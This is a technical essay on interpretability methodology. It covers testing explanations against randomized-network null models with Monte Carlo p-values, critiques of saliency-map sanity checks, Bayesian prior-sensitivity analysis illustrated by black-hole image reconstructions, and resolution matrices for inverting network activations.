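With pictures, a researcher can compare the real output and the null side by side. With scores, some nulls will come close by luck, so one null run isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* handles this by treating an explanation as an estimate, like the result of a survey. The researcher declares which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Then the researcher chooses a score T that measures how well the explanation fits, runs the same method on B null models and calculates

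p = (1 + the number of null models that score at least T) / (B + 1)

This is a Monte Carlo p-value. If the trained model were another draw from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores, so, ignoring ties, it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The added ones count the trained model's own score. Without them, a researcher whose 20 nulls all scored lower would report a p-value of zero, which 20 draws can't justify.

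Suppose a probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a film review is favourable, and is right 81% of the time. The researcher randomizes the model's weights 20 times and trains a new probe each time. These probes average 75%, and the best reaches 79%. None matches the real score, so p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. If one of the 20 probes had reached 82%, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result would not have been significant.

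With B = 20 nulls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 nulls. A researcher who tests 12 layers at a threshold of 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction has to divide that threshold by 12, which requires at least 239 nulls. *Dead Salmons* says that the test controls false positives for any B, and that several kinds of null need no more than a single pass through the network. For an SAE, each null can mean training a new dictionary, so the number of nulls is likely to stay small.

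Fixed thresholds also need care. Patil and colleagues require a trained network to beat the 95th percentile of its null scores, and each network for their main equations had 20 nulls. By the formula most software uses, the 95th percentile of 20 numbers lies just above the second highest. A network could therefore pass with one null scoring above it, for which the Monte Carlo formula gives a p-value of 0.095. Also, 15 of the 20 nulls were networks trained on five other equations, three for each, so they were probably not 15 independent draws.

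A small p-value doesn't measure how much the model contributed. In the film review example, the real probe's accuracy is 31 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the average null's is 25 points above. About four-fifths of that margin therefore doesn't depend on training the model. The null average is the method's floor, and a report should give it next to the score.

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to real probes, comparing each with 100 nulls. The first case is a film review task like the one above, using the language model BERT and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on randomized copies. The later layers did show an upward trend. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the null.

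The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already present in the input embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. Comparing the trained model with a random network of the same architecture shows how much the trained layers added, whereas comparing it with guessing attributes all of this information to the model's computation.

The baseline depends on which parts of the model are randomized. In a task of predicting the latitude and longitude of named places, the researchers kept Pythia-160M's word representations and randomized only the layers above them. Probes on the word representations alone explained about 45% of the variance. Probes after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was statistically clear. If the researchers had also randomized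 the word representations, the baseline would presumably have been much lower, and they would have credited the later layers with geographic information that was already in the word representations.

### What a random network still shares with a trained one

Critics of the saliency experiments argue that some maps should survive randomization. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, focus on networks with random top layers and intact lower ones. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake in an image, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a correct map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized the upper part of the VGG-16 network and found that many structures in the maps persisted, including faces, hats and the outline of a fish.

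Large activations also tend to stay important when the next layer's weights are random. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of units has activations at least ten times those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has about a 3% chance or less of making the larger positive contribution. The regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the map, even when the layers above are randomized.

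Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the researchers randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The map hardly changed, which was the correct result given how strongly the scores were correlated.

These points weaken any conclusion drawn from randomizing a few top layers. They apply less to the last stage of the original experiment, where no learned weights remained and Guided Backprop still produced the same picture. Even then, the trained and randomized networks share an architecture and an input, and the input may limit how much the maps can differ.

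*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) develops this last point. An image from the handwritten digit dataset contains only one digit, so a map for a trained network should highlight it. A map for a random network may well do the same, since there is nothing else to highlight. The similarity between the maps is then due more to the task than to the method.

So they designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image contains a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, each image combines two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided Backprop now highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the random ones, so it passed the test,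 as did the plain gradient.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that this test gives no reason to prefer the gradient and may be too weak to separate methods. The first conclusion seems too generous to Guided Backprop. A method that responds to the model on specially built images can still be uninformative on ordinary photographs, which are what most users have. But they show that the result of a null run depends on the task as well as the method. To find out whether a method can respond to the model, a researcher should therefore include at least one input for which a trained and an untrained network ought to give different answers.

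### The similarity measure can decide the result

Whether two maps count as similar depends on the measure. *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a response to an earlier version of the saliency experiments, attributes the maps' apparent insensitivity to randomization partly to ignoring the signs of the attributions. Including the signs changes the result for integrated gradients from a fail to a pass.

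Binder and colleagues found a more general problem in the structural similarity index, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. It compares two images patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where A and B are the two patches and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero, so the factor is close to zero. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a method that ignores the model and prints random dots gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why gradient maps did so well.

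Binder and colleagues also ran a test that changes the image instead of the model. It blurs the regions that a map ranks highest and records how far the classifier's score falls. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomization test. Both results could be right. If classifiers respond to the outlines of objects, an edge detector would pick many of the regions that matter without using any information from the classifier. The blurring test also has a weakness, which they acknowledge, because it gives the classifier partly unnatural images.

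They recommend using randomization only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) instead tries to fix the test and proposes two new versions. One averages over many samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes after randomization.

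Some scores can't detect a null. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from work that maps one network's activations onto another's. Linear CKA, a common similarity score, compares the two sets of activations without using the proposed map. Applying a random rotation to a correct map made it predict the second network's activations worse than a constant guess would, but left CKA unchanged. An acceptance rule that relied partly on CKA accepted 12 of 20 null cases. Before trusting a score, it is worth breaking the explanation on purpose to see whether the score falls.

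### Passing is not the same as being right

An interpretability output that changes when the weights change depends on the weights, but it may still describe them wrongly. *Dead Salmons* includes a toy network with an input that is 0 or 1, two hidden units that each copy it, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that only the first unit matters. The network still gives the right answer every time if the second unit is switched off, so this explanation fits perfectly and would probably score better than explanations of any number of random networks. But the explanation that only the second unit matters fits equally well, and testing more random networks can't distinguish between them. Intervening on the units rules out both. Forcing the first unit to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which contradicts the second explanation, and the same test on the second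 unit contradicts the first, so a correct explanation must include both units.

People often name an SAE feature after whatever is unusually common where it is active. *Null Controls* tests this practice in the Pythia language models. The paper accepts a name if a particular next word is more than four times as common where the feature is active as elsewhere. This rule rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled versions of real features. The researchers then took the features with the strongest associations and removed each one's contribution from the model's activations. If the name describes what the feature does, removing it should worsen predictions of that word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active.

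The names are therefore informative, since 45% is far above the rate for the controls. But someone who relied on the perfect null result would have accepted every name, and the second test supported fewer than half. The share of names it supported ranged from 24% to 58% across the four layers tested. Some unsupported names may still be correct, because removing a feature has little effect when another part of the network carries the same information, as in the toy network with two copies. The nulls were also fairly easy to reject. Even the noisy copies of real features kept little of the original association with a word, so a closer imitation might have passed.

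## Changing the prior and measuring what moves

A null run doesn't show how much a real output would change if the method had a different prior. Robust Bayesian analysis is the field of statistics that studies questions like this. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Most of its tools need a probability for every candidate, which few interpretability methods supply, so it is easiest to start with an example that has the probabilities built in.

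### An invented unit

In this made-up example, a method has to label a unit in an image classifier as a detector of dog faces, fur or grass. The method's design gives it a prior of 0.7 for faces, 0.2 for fur and 0.1 for grass. The unit passed a test by responding more to close-ups of dogs than to other photographs. A face detector would pass this test 60% of the time, a fur detector 50% and a grass detector 10%.

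| Label | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog faces | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Fur | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The method reports "dog faces, 79%", which sounds like a fairly solid finding. But the posterior odds of faces over fur are 4.2, and they are the product of the prior odds and the ratio of the likelihoods:

4.2 = 3.5 × 1.2

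Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 1.435 = 1.253 + 0.182. About 87% of the log-odds come from the prior, and the rest come from the test, which hardly distinguishes faces from fur.

The odds of "dog faces" over "grass" are 42, the product of prior odds of 7 and a likelihood ratio of 6, so the prior supplies only 52% of the log-odds. How much of "dog faces" comes from the prior therefore depends on the alternative. A real output should be compared with the alternative that a sceptical reader would propose.

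The percentage stops making sense when the prior and evidence terms have opposite signs. Suppose a second unit passes a different test, which fur detectors pass 60% of the time and the other two kinds pass 10% of the time. With the same prior, the posterior is 0.60 for fur, 0.35 for faces and 0.05 for grass. The log-odds of fur over faces are 0.539 = −1.253 + 1.792, so the prior's "share" would be minus 232%. Reporting the two terms separately is safer.

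A flat prior lowers the first unit's probability of faces from 0.79 to 0.50. But, as with pixels, which prior counts as flat depends on how the labels are described. If the list split fur into short fur and long fur, each with a likelihood of 0.5, a flat prior over the four labels would give faces a probability of 0.35.

### Making the prior stronger or weaker

Power-scaling changes the prior without replacing it, by raising each prior probability to a power, α (alpha), and rescaling the results to sum to one. Powers below 1 flatten the prior and powers above 1 sharpen it. Scaling the likelihood the same way is roughly like having less data when α is below 1 and more when it is above 1. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) recommends scaling each and comparing the results. For the two invented units, the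 leading label's probability changes as follows.

| | As reported | Prior, α = 0.5 | Prior, α = 2 | Likelihood, α = 0.5 | Likelihood, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, faces | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Second unit, fur | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

For the first unit, changing the prior has a much larger effect than changing the likelihood, so the evidence is weak compared with the prior. For the second, changing either one has a large effect, and the two effects oppose each other. Kallioinen and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of prior-data conflict.

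In one of their cases, a model predicted body fat from 13 simpler measurements, such as height and wrist circumference. Every measurement's coefficient had the same prior, a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates all looked reasonable. But when they applied power-scaling, the wrist coefficient had a prior sensitivity of 0.12, while no other coefficient exceeded 0.03. (Sensitivity here is how far the posterior shifts per doubling of α, and Kallioinen and colleagues suggest taking notice at 0.05.) Wrists vary far less between people than waists do, so the wrist needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, and the shared prior was pulling that coefficient towards zero. Once they scaled the priors to the data, the wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86. A probe with one penalty for all its weights could have the same problem if some of its inputs vary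 much less than others.

The calculation takes little compute because it reuses existing samples instead of fitting the model again. To see the effect of raising the prior p to the power α, the researcher weights each sample θ by p(θ)^(α − 1) and recalculates the averages.

Power-scaling can miss a prior's influence. It leaves a flat prior flat and, like raising the guidance strength, can't restore what a manifold constraint has excluded. It also tests only small changes of one kind. In a study of a drug for ear infections, Kallioinen and colleagues found that an unreasonable prior on one parameter also affected estimates of other parameters, which power-scaling had not flagged. They warn against adjusting a prior until the warnings disappear, because that would hide the problem.

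Part of power-scaling analysis carries over directly to interpretability. In the tilted distribution p(x) exp(βs(x)), raising the likelihood factor to the power α is the same as multiplying the guidance strength β by α. Doubling a penalty's weight λ squares the corresponding prior. People who compare images at several values of β or λ are therefore already doing part of a power-scaling analysis, though they probably call it tuning.

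The reweighting could carry over too, though this is a proposal. For a batch of images sampled at one guidance strength, weighting each image by exp((α − 1)βs(x)) estimates what a slightly different strength would give, and it requires only the activations. Reweighting for a different prior is harder because it requires the generator's probability for each image, and it quickly becomes unreliable as images get larger. If 1,000 pixels are independent and normally distributed, the logarithm of an image's prior density varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 22. With α = 1.01 the weights differ modestly, but with α = 2 one image could outweigh all the others combined.

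### When the prior and the evidence conflict

In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) say that a prior conflicts with the data when it puts most of its weight on possibilities under which the data would be surprising. To test for this, they work out what data the prior predicts and how often it predicts data as improbable as the observed data.

In one example, a coin-like process has an unknown success rate, with a prior centered around 20%. If ten trials produce one success, a result at least that improbable would occur 74% of the time under the prior, so there is no conflict. If they produce nine successes, a result at least that improbable would occur only 0.0117% of the time, which indicates a conflict.

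For the second invented unit, the prior gave the observed result a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.20. That isn't surprising by the usual standards, even though power-scaling showed that the prior and the likelihood moved the posterior in opposite directions. One test result is probably too little data for this check, and a researcher would need several tests of the same unit.

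Evans and Moshonov insist on first checking whether the data would be surprising under every candidate, a step that is easy to skip in interpretability. If the likelihoods for the first unit had been 0.006, 0.005 and 0.001, the posterior for faces would still be 0.79, because only the ratios matter. But the result would have been extremely unlikely under all three labels, so the sensible conclusion would be that the unit detects something that isn't on the list. Changing the prior over those three labels would not reveal this.

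The exact shape of the prior becomes important when the prior and the data conflict. Take two priors for an unknown number, both centred on zero and giving a 50% chance that it lies between −1 and 1. One is a bell curve, and the other is a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme values much more likely. After a measurement of 1 with a standard error of 1, the posterior averages are 0.69 and 0.52. After a measurement of 10 with the same standard error, they are 6.87 and 9.80. Few people could say in advance which of the two priors they held, and the choice makes little difference unless the measurement is far from zero. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, prove more generally that a family of inferences is robust to the prior when there is no conflict, but may not be when there is.

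Nobody seems to have run a formal check of this kind on an interpretability output. For a generative prior, one could sample images without guidance, record the unit's activations, and compare them with its activations on real photographs. If many photographs activate the unit more than almost any sampled image does, the prior covers the unit's preferred inputs poorly, and small differences between generators will probably matter.

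### Bounds over a class of priors

Trying three or four priors leaves open what a fifth would have done. Global sensitivity analysis starts instead from a whole class of priors and finds the full range of posteriors that they produce. The most common class is the ε-contamination class, which contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × q

where q can be any distribution over the candidates. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error in the base prior that someone considers possible. At ε = 0.2, a fifth of the prior could be anything at all.

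For the first invented unit, the posterior probability of faces under such a prior is

[(1 − ε) × 0.42 + ε × 0.6 × q(faces)] / [(1 − ε) × 0.53 + ε × (0.6 × q(faces) + 0.5 × q(fur) + 0.1 × q(grass))]

where 0.53 is the sum of the products in the first table. To make this as small as possible, q should add nothing to the top and as much as it can to the bottom, so it should put everything on fur, the rival with the highest likelihood. With ε = 0.2 that gives

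0.336 / (0.424 + 0.1) = 0.64

To make it as large as possible, q should put everything on faces:

(0.336 + 0.12) / (0.424 + 0.12) = 0.84

So if up to a fifth of the prior is wrong, in whatever way, the posterior for faces lies between 0.64 and 0.84. The lower bound falls to one half when ε is 0.38. Someone who thinks more than 38% of the method's prior could be wrong can't be sure that faces are more likely than not.

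It is enough to check the extreme cases because, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains, every prior in the class is a mixture of those that put all the contamination on one candidate. Al-Labadi and Evans give the general formulas, which they trace to Huber in 1973. With k = ε/(1 − ε), P for the original posterior probability and m for the sum of the products,

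smallest = P / (1 + k × highest rival likelihood / m)

largest = (P + k × own likelihood / m) / (1 + k × own likelihood / m)

Splitting fur into short and long doesn't change these bounds, provided that the two together keep the old prior of 0.2 and each has the old likelihood. This is an advantage over the flat prior, which depends on how the categories are divided.

The bounds also show which part of the prior most needs checking. If the only doubt were whether the method had underrated grass, contamination of 0.2 could lower the posterior for faces no further than 0.76. Nearly all the risk comes from doubt about fur. *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions* (Moreno, Martinez and Cano, 1996) applies the same idea to whether an unknown number is below zero. With ε = 0.2 and a measurement of exactly zero, the posterior probability could vary over a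 range 0.21 wide. Doubt about the middle half of the prior alone accounted for 0.17, and doubt about either tail alone for 0.03. Fixing how much of the middle lay on each side of zero shrank the range to 0.087. When the measurement was 1, no further detail about the tails would have narrowed the range.

Different classes of priors can give quite different bounds for the same ε. The total variation class includes every prior within a total variation distance of ε from the base prior. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) points out that this class is larger, because it includes priors that rule out something the base prior allowed. For the first unit, it allows the whole 0.2 to move from fur to faces, which widens the posterior range to 0.59–0.98. Saying that a result is "robust to a 20% change in the prior" therefore doesn't mean much without naming the class.

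The class can also be too large to be useful. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, notes that allowing every possible prior usually gives bounds of 0 and 1, as happens here at ε = 1. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, show that this can happen with classes that look much more restrictive. They consider models that match the true process on arbitrarily many summary measurements, or lie arbitrarily close to it by standard measures of distance. Even with unlimited data of finite precision, some of these models make the largest possible prediction error. So wide bounds aren't always evidence against an output, since the class may contain priors that nobody would defend.

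### How far the evidence moved the answer

Another way to measure the prior's role is to calculate the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. For the first unit, it is 0.056 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is small compared with the 0.357 nats that would have resulted from a test proving that the unit detects faces. A small divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the output depends on its prior.

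Suppose the prior for faces had been 0.99 and the evidence had favoured faces over every alternative by 1,000 to 1. The divergence would be only 0.01 nats, because the prior was already close to 1. But the ε = 0.2 bounds would keep the posterior above 0.999, so almost any prior would lead to the same conclusion. Conversely, the second invented unit has a divergence of 0.38 nats, about seven times that of the first unit, yet its posterior for fur can lie anywhere from 0.53 to 0.77, a slightly wider range than the first unit's.

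The second unit's range is wider after the evidence than before it, which statisticians call dilation. The priors in the class give fur a probability between 0.16 and 0.36, a width of 0.20, and the posteriors have a width of 0.24. The range widened even though the evidence raised the probability of fur under every prior in the class.

The divergence measures how much we learned relative to one prior, and the bounds measure how much the conclusion would differ under other priors. The log-odds split compares the contributions of the prior and the evidence, but only for one pair of candidates. The divergence is the number to use for deciding whether the test was worth running. A reader deciding whether to believe "dog faces" needs the bounds, and probably also the log-odds split between "dog faces" and "fur".

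### One black hole under four priors

Real outputs are rarely a choice among three labels. For images, the best method to copy comes from astronomy, where researchers also have to reconstruct something that nobody can look at directly.

In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope team published the first picture of M87\*, the giant black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. The telescope is a network of radio dishes around the world. Each pair of dishes measures one component of the image, roughly the strength of a wave pattern of one width and direction. There are far too few pairs to determine the whole image, so infinitely many images fit the measurements. Most of them are nonsense, and every reconstruction therefore needs a prior to choose among them.

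In *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024) kept the data and the reconstruction procedure fixed and swapped the prior. They trained four image generators to serve as priors. One learned from small photographs of everyday things such as cars and dogs, one from detailed simulations of gas around a black hole, and one from a simpler black hole model that produces crescents. The fourth learned from photographs of celebrities' faces and was included to see what a strong and presumably wrong prior would do.

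All four priors produced images that contained a ring and fit the measurements acceptably. The ring is the most convincing part because bright rings aren't a standard feature of everyday objects or celebrities' faces, although in some of the face-prior images an eye formed the ring. To go beyond visual impressions, Feng and colleagues then measured the same features in every set of images.

| Feature | What happened across the priors |
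|---|---|
| Diameter | Agreed within the error bars, mostly 41 to 45 microarcseconds |
| Position of the brightest part | Roughly consistent |
| Difference in brightness around the ring | Roughly consistent, least so on the day with the fewest observations |
| Width of the ring | About 9 microarcseconds with the detailed simulations, about 20 with the crescents |
| Brightness of the centre, relative to the ring | About 0.02 with the detailed simulations, up to 0.26 with the crescents |
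| Faint patch to the southwest | Present under three priors, absent with the crescents |

With only one prior, nobody could have said whether the southwest patch was real. Feng and colleagues classify the patch as prior-dependent, but it could still be real. The crescent prior cannot produce light outside its ring, so the patch's absence under that prior is not strong evidence against it.

They also ran the procedure on simulated measurements of known images, including one of a "double" source, which isn't a ring. The reconstruction was poor with the prior from detailed simulations, which strongly favors a thin ring. Its similarity to the true image was 0.49, compared with 0.94 for the everyday-objects prior. Yet both reconstructions fit the measurements about equally well, so a reader can't use the fit to decide which prior to trust.

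The results also looked more certain as the priors became more restrictive. With the everyday-objects prior, the images were most uncertain on the day with the fewest observations, as they should be, but with the two black hole priors, uncertainty did not rise that day. An output may therefore barely vary between samples because the prior is strong.

### Carrying the method over

Researchers have tried part of this approach on neural networks. Zhou and colleagues replaced their image generator with one trained only on faces, varied the guidance strength, and concluded that readers should understand such explanations relative to the chosen prior. Researchers have also changed a verbalizer's example texts, as in the Carthage experiment. For linear reconstructions of inputs, a table called the resolution matrix gives the prior's influence directly. No one seems to have tested contamination bounds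 on interpretability outputs.

The bounds are hard to use mainly because someone would have to justify the likelihoods, such as the 60% chance that a face detector passes the test. One option is to train small networks that contain units with known functions, run the test on them and count how many units pass. Without such counts, the bounds depend on an arbitrary choice of β, so a researcher should at least calculate them for several values of β.

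Swapping priors doesn't need likelihoods, so it suits most real outputs better. The first step is to write down, before seeing any results, a class of priors that someone could defend for the question. For a synthesized image, this might be two or three generators trained on different collections of photographs, plus a simple smoothness penalty. One deliberately inappropriate prior is also useful, as the celebrity faces were.

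The outputs are comparable only if the unit responds equally strongly under each prior. The astronomers knew the noise in their measurements, so they knew how closely an image should fit the data. A unit has no such noise level, so the researcher has to choose a target activation and adjust β separately for each prior until the samples reach it on average. In the earlier example with streets, peppers and coloured noise, 41% of the images at β = 1 were peppers and the average activation was 1.24. Suppose a different generator gives peppers half of the prior, noise 0.1% and streets the rest. At the same β, peppers rise to 85%, but the average activation also rises, to 1.87. Lowering β to about 0.23 brings the activation back to 1.24, and peppers then make up 61%. Much of the rise from 41% to 85% therefore came from the stronger response. If a prior can't reach the target at any β, the researcher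 should report that.

Each prior must also be run several times to distinguish the effect of changing the prior from ordinary variation between runs. Feng and colleagues checked something similar by splitting one set of training images in half and training a separate generator on each half. The measured features usually agreed within their error bars, so the large differences in ring width came from the kind of prior rather than from chance differences in training.

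Finally, someone has to measure the same features in every output. For the dog unit, these might be the share of images that contain eyes, the share that contain fur and no face, and the typical colours. The people counting should not know which prior produced which image. The report then lists which features appear under every prior and which appear only under some. A result such as "fur under all four priors, eyes only under the two trained on pets" is much more useful than the single best-looking picture.

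### Who chooses the class, and what its members share

A researcher who wants a stable result can choose nearly identical priors, and a critic can make any result look fragile by adding absurd ones. Pericchi lists four requirements from Berger for a good class of priors: it should be easy to specify and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and usable in problems with many dimensions. These requirements rule out some bad classes, but whether a class is large enough is still a judgement. When much depends on the output, as in a safety audit, it seems reasonable to let someone who doubts the result choose at least one of the priors.

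Agreement is also weaker evidence when the priors share a bias. Suppose three teams label the first invented unit with priors for faces, fur and grass of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). Their posteriors for faces are 0.69, 0.79 and 0.86. All three teams started out favouring faces, so their agreement gives little independent confirmation. The evidence favours faces over fur by only 1.2 to 1.

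All four of Feng and colleagues' priors assumed a compact, centred object within a field of view 128 microarcseconds across, so the experiment can't show whether the ring depends on those assumptions. They suggest that basic statistics shared by photographs of objects and faces may be enough to produce a ring within a restricted field of view. They also found a subtler bias in the everyday-objects prior. Cars, horizons and standing animals contain many horizontal and vertical lines, and the prior gave a simulated ring a square corner. The corner disappeared when they trained on warped versions of the photographs, or on random patterns with no preferred direction. Image generators used in interpretability often learn from photographs that people chose to put online, in which the subject tends to be centred and upright. Swapping one such generator for another doesn't test the effect of that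 preference, so at least one of the priors being compared should lack it.

Compute limits how many priors anyone can test. Each black hole prior required its own generator, and each reconstruction took 100,000 optimization steps. For an SAE or a verbalizer, a new prior usually means repeating the training. Power-scaling takes almost no extra compute when samples and their probabilities are available, and the contamination bounds take a few lines of arithmetic. It makes sense to do these checks first where possible, and to train new generators or dictionaries when the checks show that the answer could change or when they can't test the assumption in dispute.

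## Checking reconstructed inputs

Researchers use input inversion, which reconstructs an input from its activations, to find out how much information about the input a layer retains. If a reconstruction from the last layer has the original photograph's colours, that layer presumably still carries colour information. Researchers can also compare the reconstruction with the original, a check that is rare in interpretability. But a matching detail may still come from the prior, as when a generator trained on holiday photographs supplies a blue sky.

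### From matching activations to generating images

Much of the later work builds on Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to minimize

‖f(x) − a‖² + λR(x)

where a is the recorded activations, f(x) is the activations that image x produces, and the first term is the total squared difference between them. The penalty R(x) mainly favours smooth images. They chose its weight partly by eye, and for the deepest layers it was a hundred times larger than for the first ones, because they wanted images that people could make sense of.

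Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a decoder, a second network that predicts a photograph from the activations it produces in the first. The method has no hand-written penalty, but the decoder learns what photographs look like from its training set. Because they trained it on squared error, its output approximates the average of all natural images that could have produced the activations. The average is sharp where those images agree and blurred where they differ, so the blur indicates which details the activations leave undetermined. However, the average itself may not produce those activations.

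Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the top layers were sharper, but lost the original colours and positions. The decoder's reconstructions from the same network were blurry, but the colours and rough positions were mostly right. The decoder could in principle have predicted the colours from the content, so Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted the last layer's activations for an apple they had recoloured green and blue, to illustrate that colour information survives in that layer. A detail missing from a reconstruction may therefore still be present in the activations.

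The choice of score matters too, because a reconstruction can match the features much better without being any closer to the original image. Both papers inverted HOG, a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images reproduced the HOG values with an error of 28%, against 66% for an older method, HOGgle. But when Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the images with the original photographs, the two methods had similar errors, 0.63 and 0.61, while their own decoder had an error of 0.24.

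The next step was to use a generator as the prior. In *BigGAN-based Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2020) reconstructed photographs that people had looked at in a brain scanner. They used the generator BigGAN to produce about 100,000 candidates for each photograph, then ranked the candidates by how well a model of the visual cortex could predict the recorded brain response from them. BigGAN can only generate images in the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, few of which show people. The researchers mapped "many humans" to 11 of these categories, such as ballplayer and soccer ball. A photograph of a crowded church would therefore probably be reconstructed as a sports scene, however clear the brain signal was.

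### A case with an exact answer

If the activations are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the prior is a bell curve, one can calculate the prior's contribution exactly. Take an input that is a single number, x. The prior has mean x₀ and variance s. The activation is a = gx + e, where g is the gain and e is noise with mean zero and variance n. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

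−(x − x₀)²/2s − (a − gx)²/2n

Setting its derivative to zero gives the most probable value, which is also the average because the posterior is a bell curve:

x̂ = (x₀/s + ga/n) / (1/s + g²/n)

To see how this depends on the true input, substitute gx + e for a:

x̂ = rx + (1 − r)x₀ + noise, where r = g²s / (g²s + n)

So the reconstruction weights the true input by r and the prior's mean by 1 − r. The table shows three independent quantities with different gains, all with a noise variance of 1. The last column gives the reconstruction when the true value is 2, the prior mean is 0 and the noise happens to be zero.

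| Gain | Share, prior variance 1 | Share, prior variance 9 | Reconstruction of a true 2, prior variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.89 | |

With a prior variance of 1, the activations determine the equivalent of 1.4 quantities out of 3. The third quantity makes up the null space, the set of input changes that don't affect the activations, so its reconstruction is the prior mean whatever its true value is.

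Raising the prior variance to 9 increases the total to 1.89, although the gains and the noise have not changed. The share therefore depends on the prior as well as the activations, and a report that gives a share without stating the prior is incomplete. The weaker prior also increases the noise term in the reconstruction of the second quantity from 0.5e to 0.9e.

With many inputs and activations, the gains form a matrix G, and the same steps give

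x̂ = Rx + (I − R)x₀ + noise, where R = SGᵀ(GSGᵀ + N)⁻¹G

Here S and N are the covariance matrices of the prior and the noise, I is the identity matrix, and R is the resolution matrix. Atmospheric scientists, who infer temperatures at many heights from a limited number of satellite measurements, know R from Clive Rodgers's work as the averaging kernel. The trace of R, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the number of quantities that the activations determine.

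The other entries show how the quantities mix. Suppose one noiseless activation records the sum of two pixels, and the prior treats the pixels as independent and equally variable. Both rows of R are then (½, ½), so the trace is 1 and each pixel's reconstruction depends equally on both pixels. If the pixels are 0.9 and 0.1 and the prior mean is 0.5 for both, the reconstruction is 0.5 and 0.5. A prior with means of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.8 and 0.2, which is close to the true values, but it would give the same reconstruction if the true pixels were 0.1 and 0.9.

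The reconstruction of a quantity in the null space can even change with the activation. Take the quantities with gains of 1 and 0, and suppose the prior gives them a correlation of 0.8. When the first rises by 1, the reconstruction of the second rises by 0.4, but when only the second rises, its reconstruction stays the same. A null run with shuffled activations would show that the second reconstruction depends on the activation, which is true but misleading. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder reconstructed colour in this way. They computed HOG and similar features from greyscale versions of the photographs, so the features contained no colour, yet the decoder often gave the sky, sea and grass the right colours. It left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

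### Applying it to a network

Networks are nearly linear for very small changes to an input, so we can replace G with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels, and calculate R around one image. The network that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted takes 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers, and its last layer has 1,000 activations. The trace of R can't exceed the number of activations, so over 99% of the independent small changes to the image are in the null space, and only the prior can determine them.

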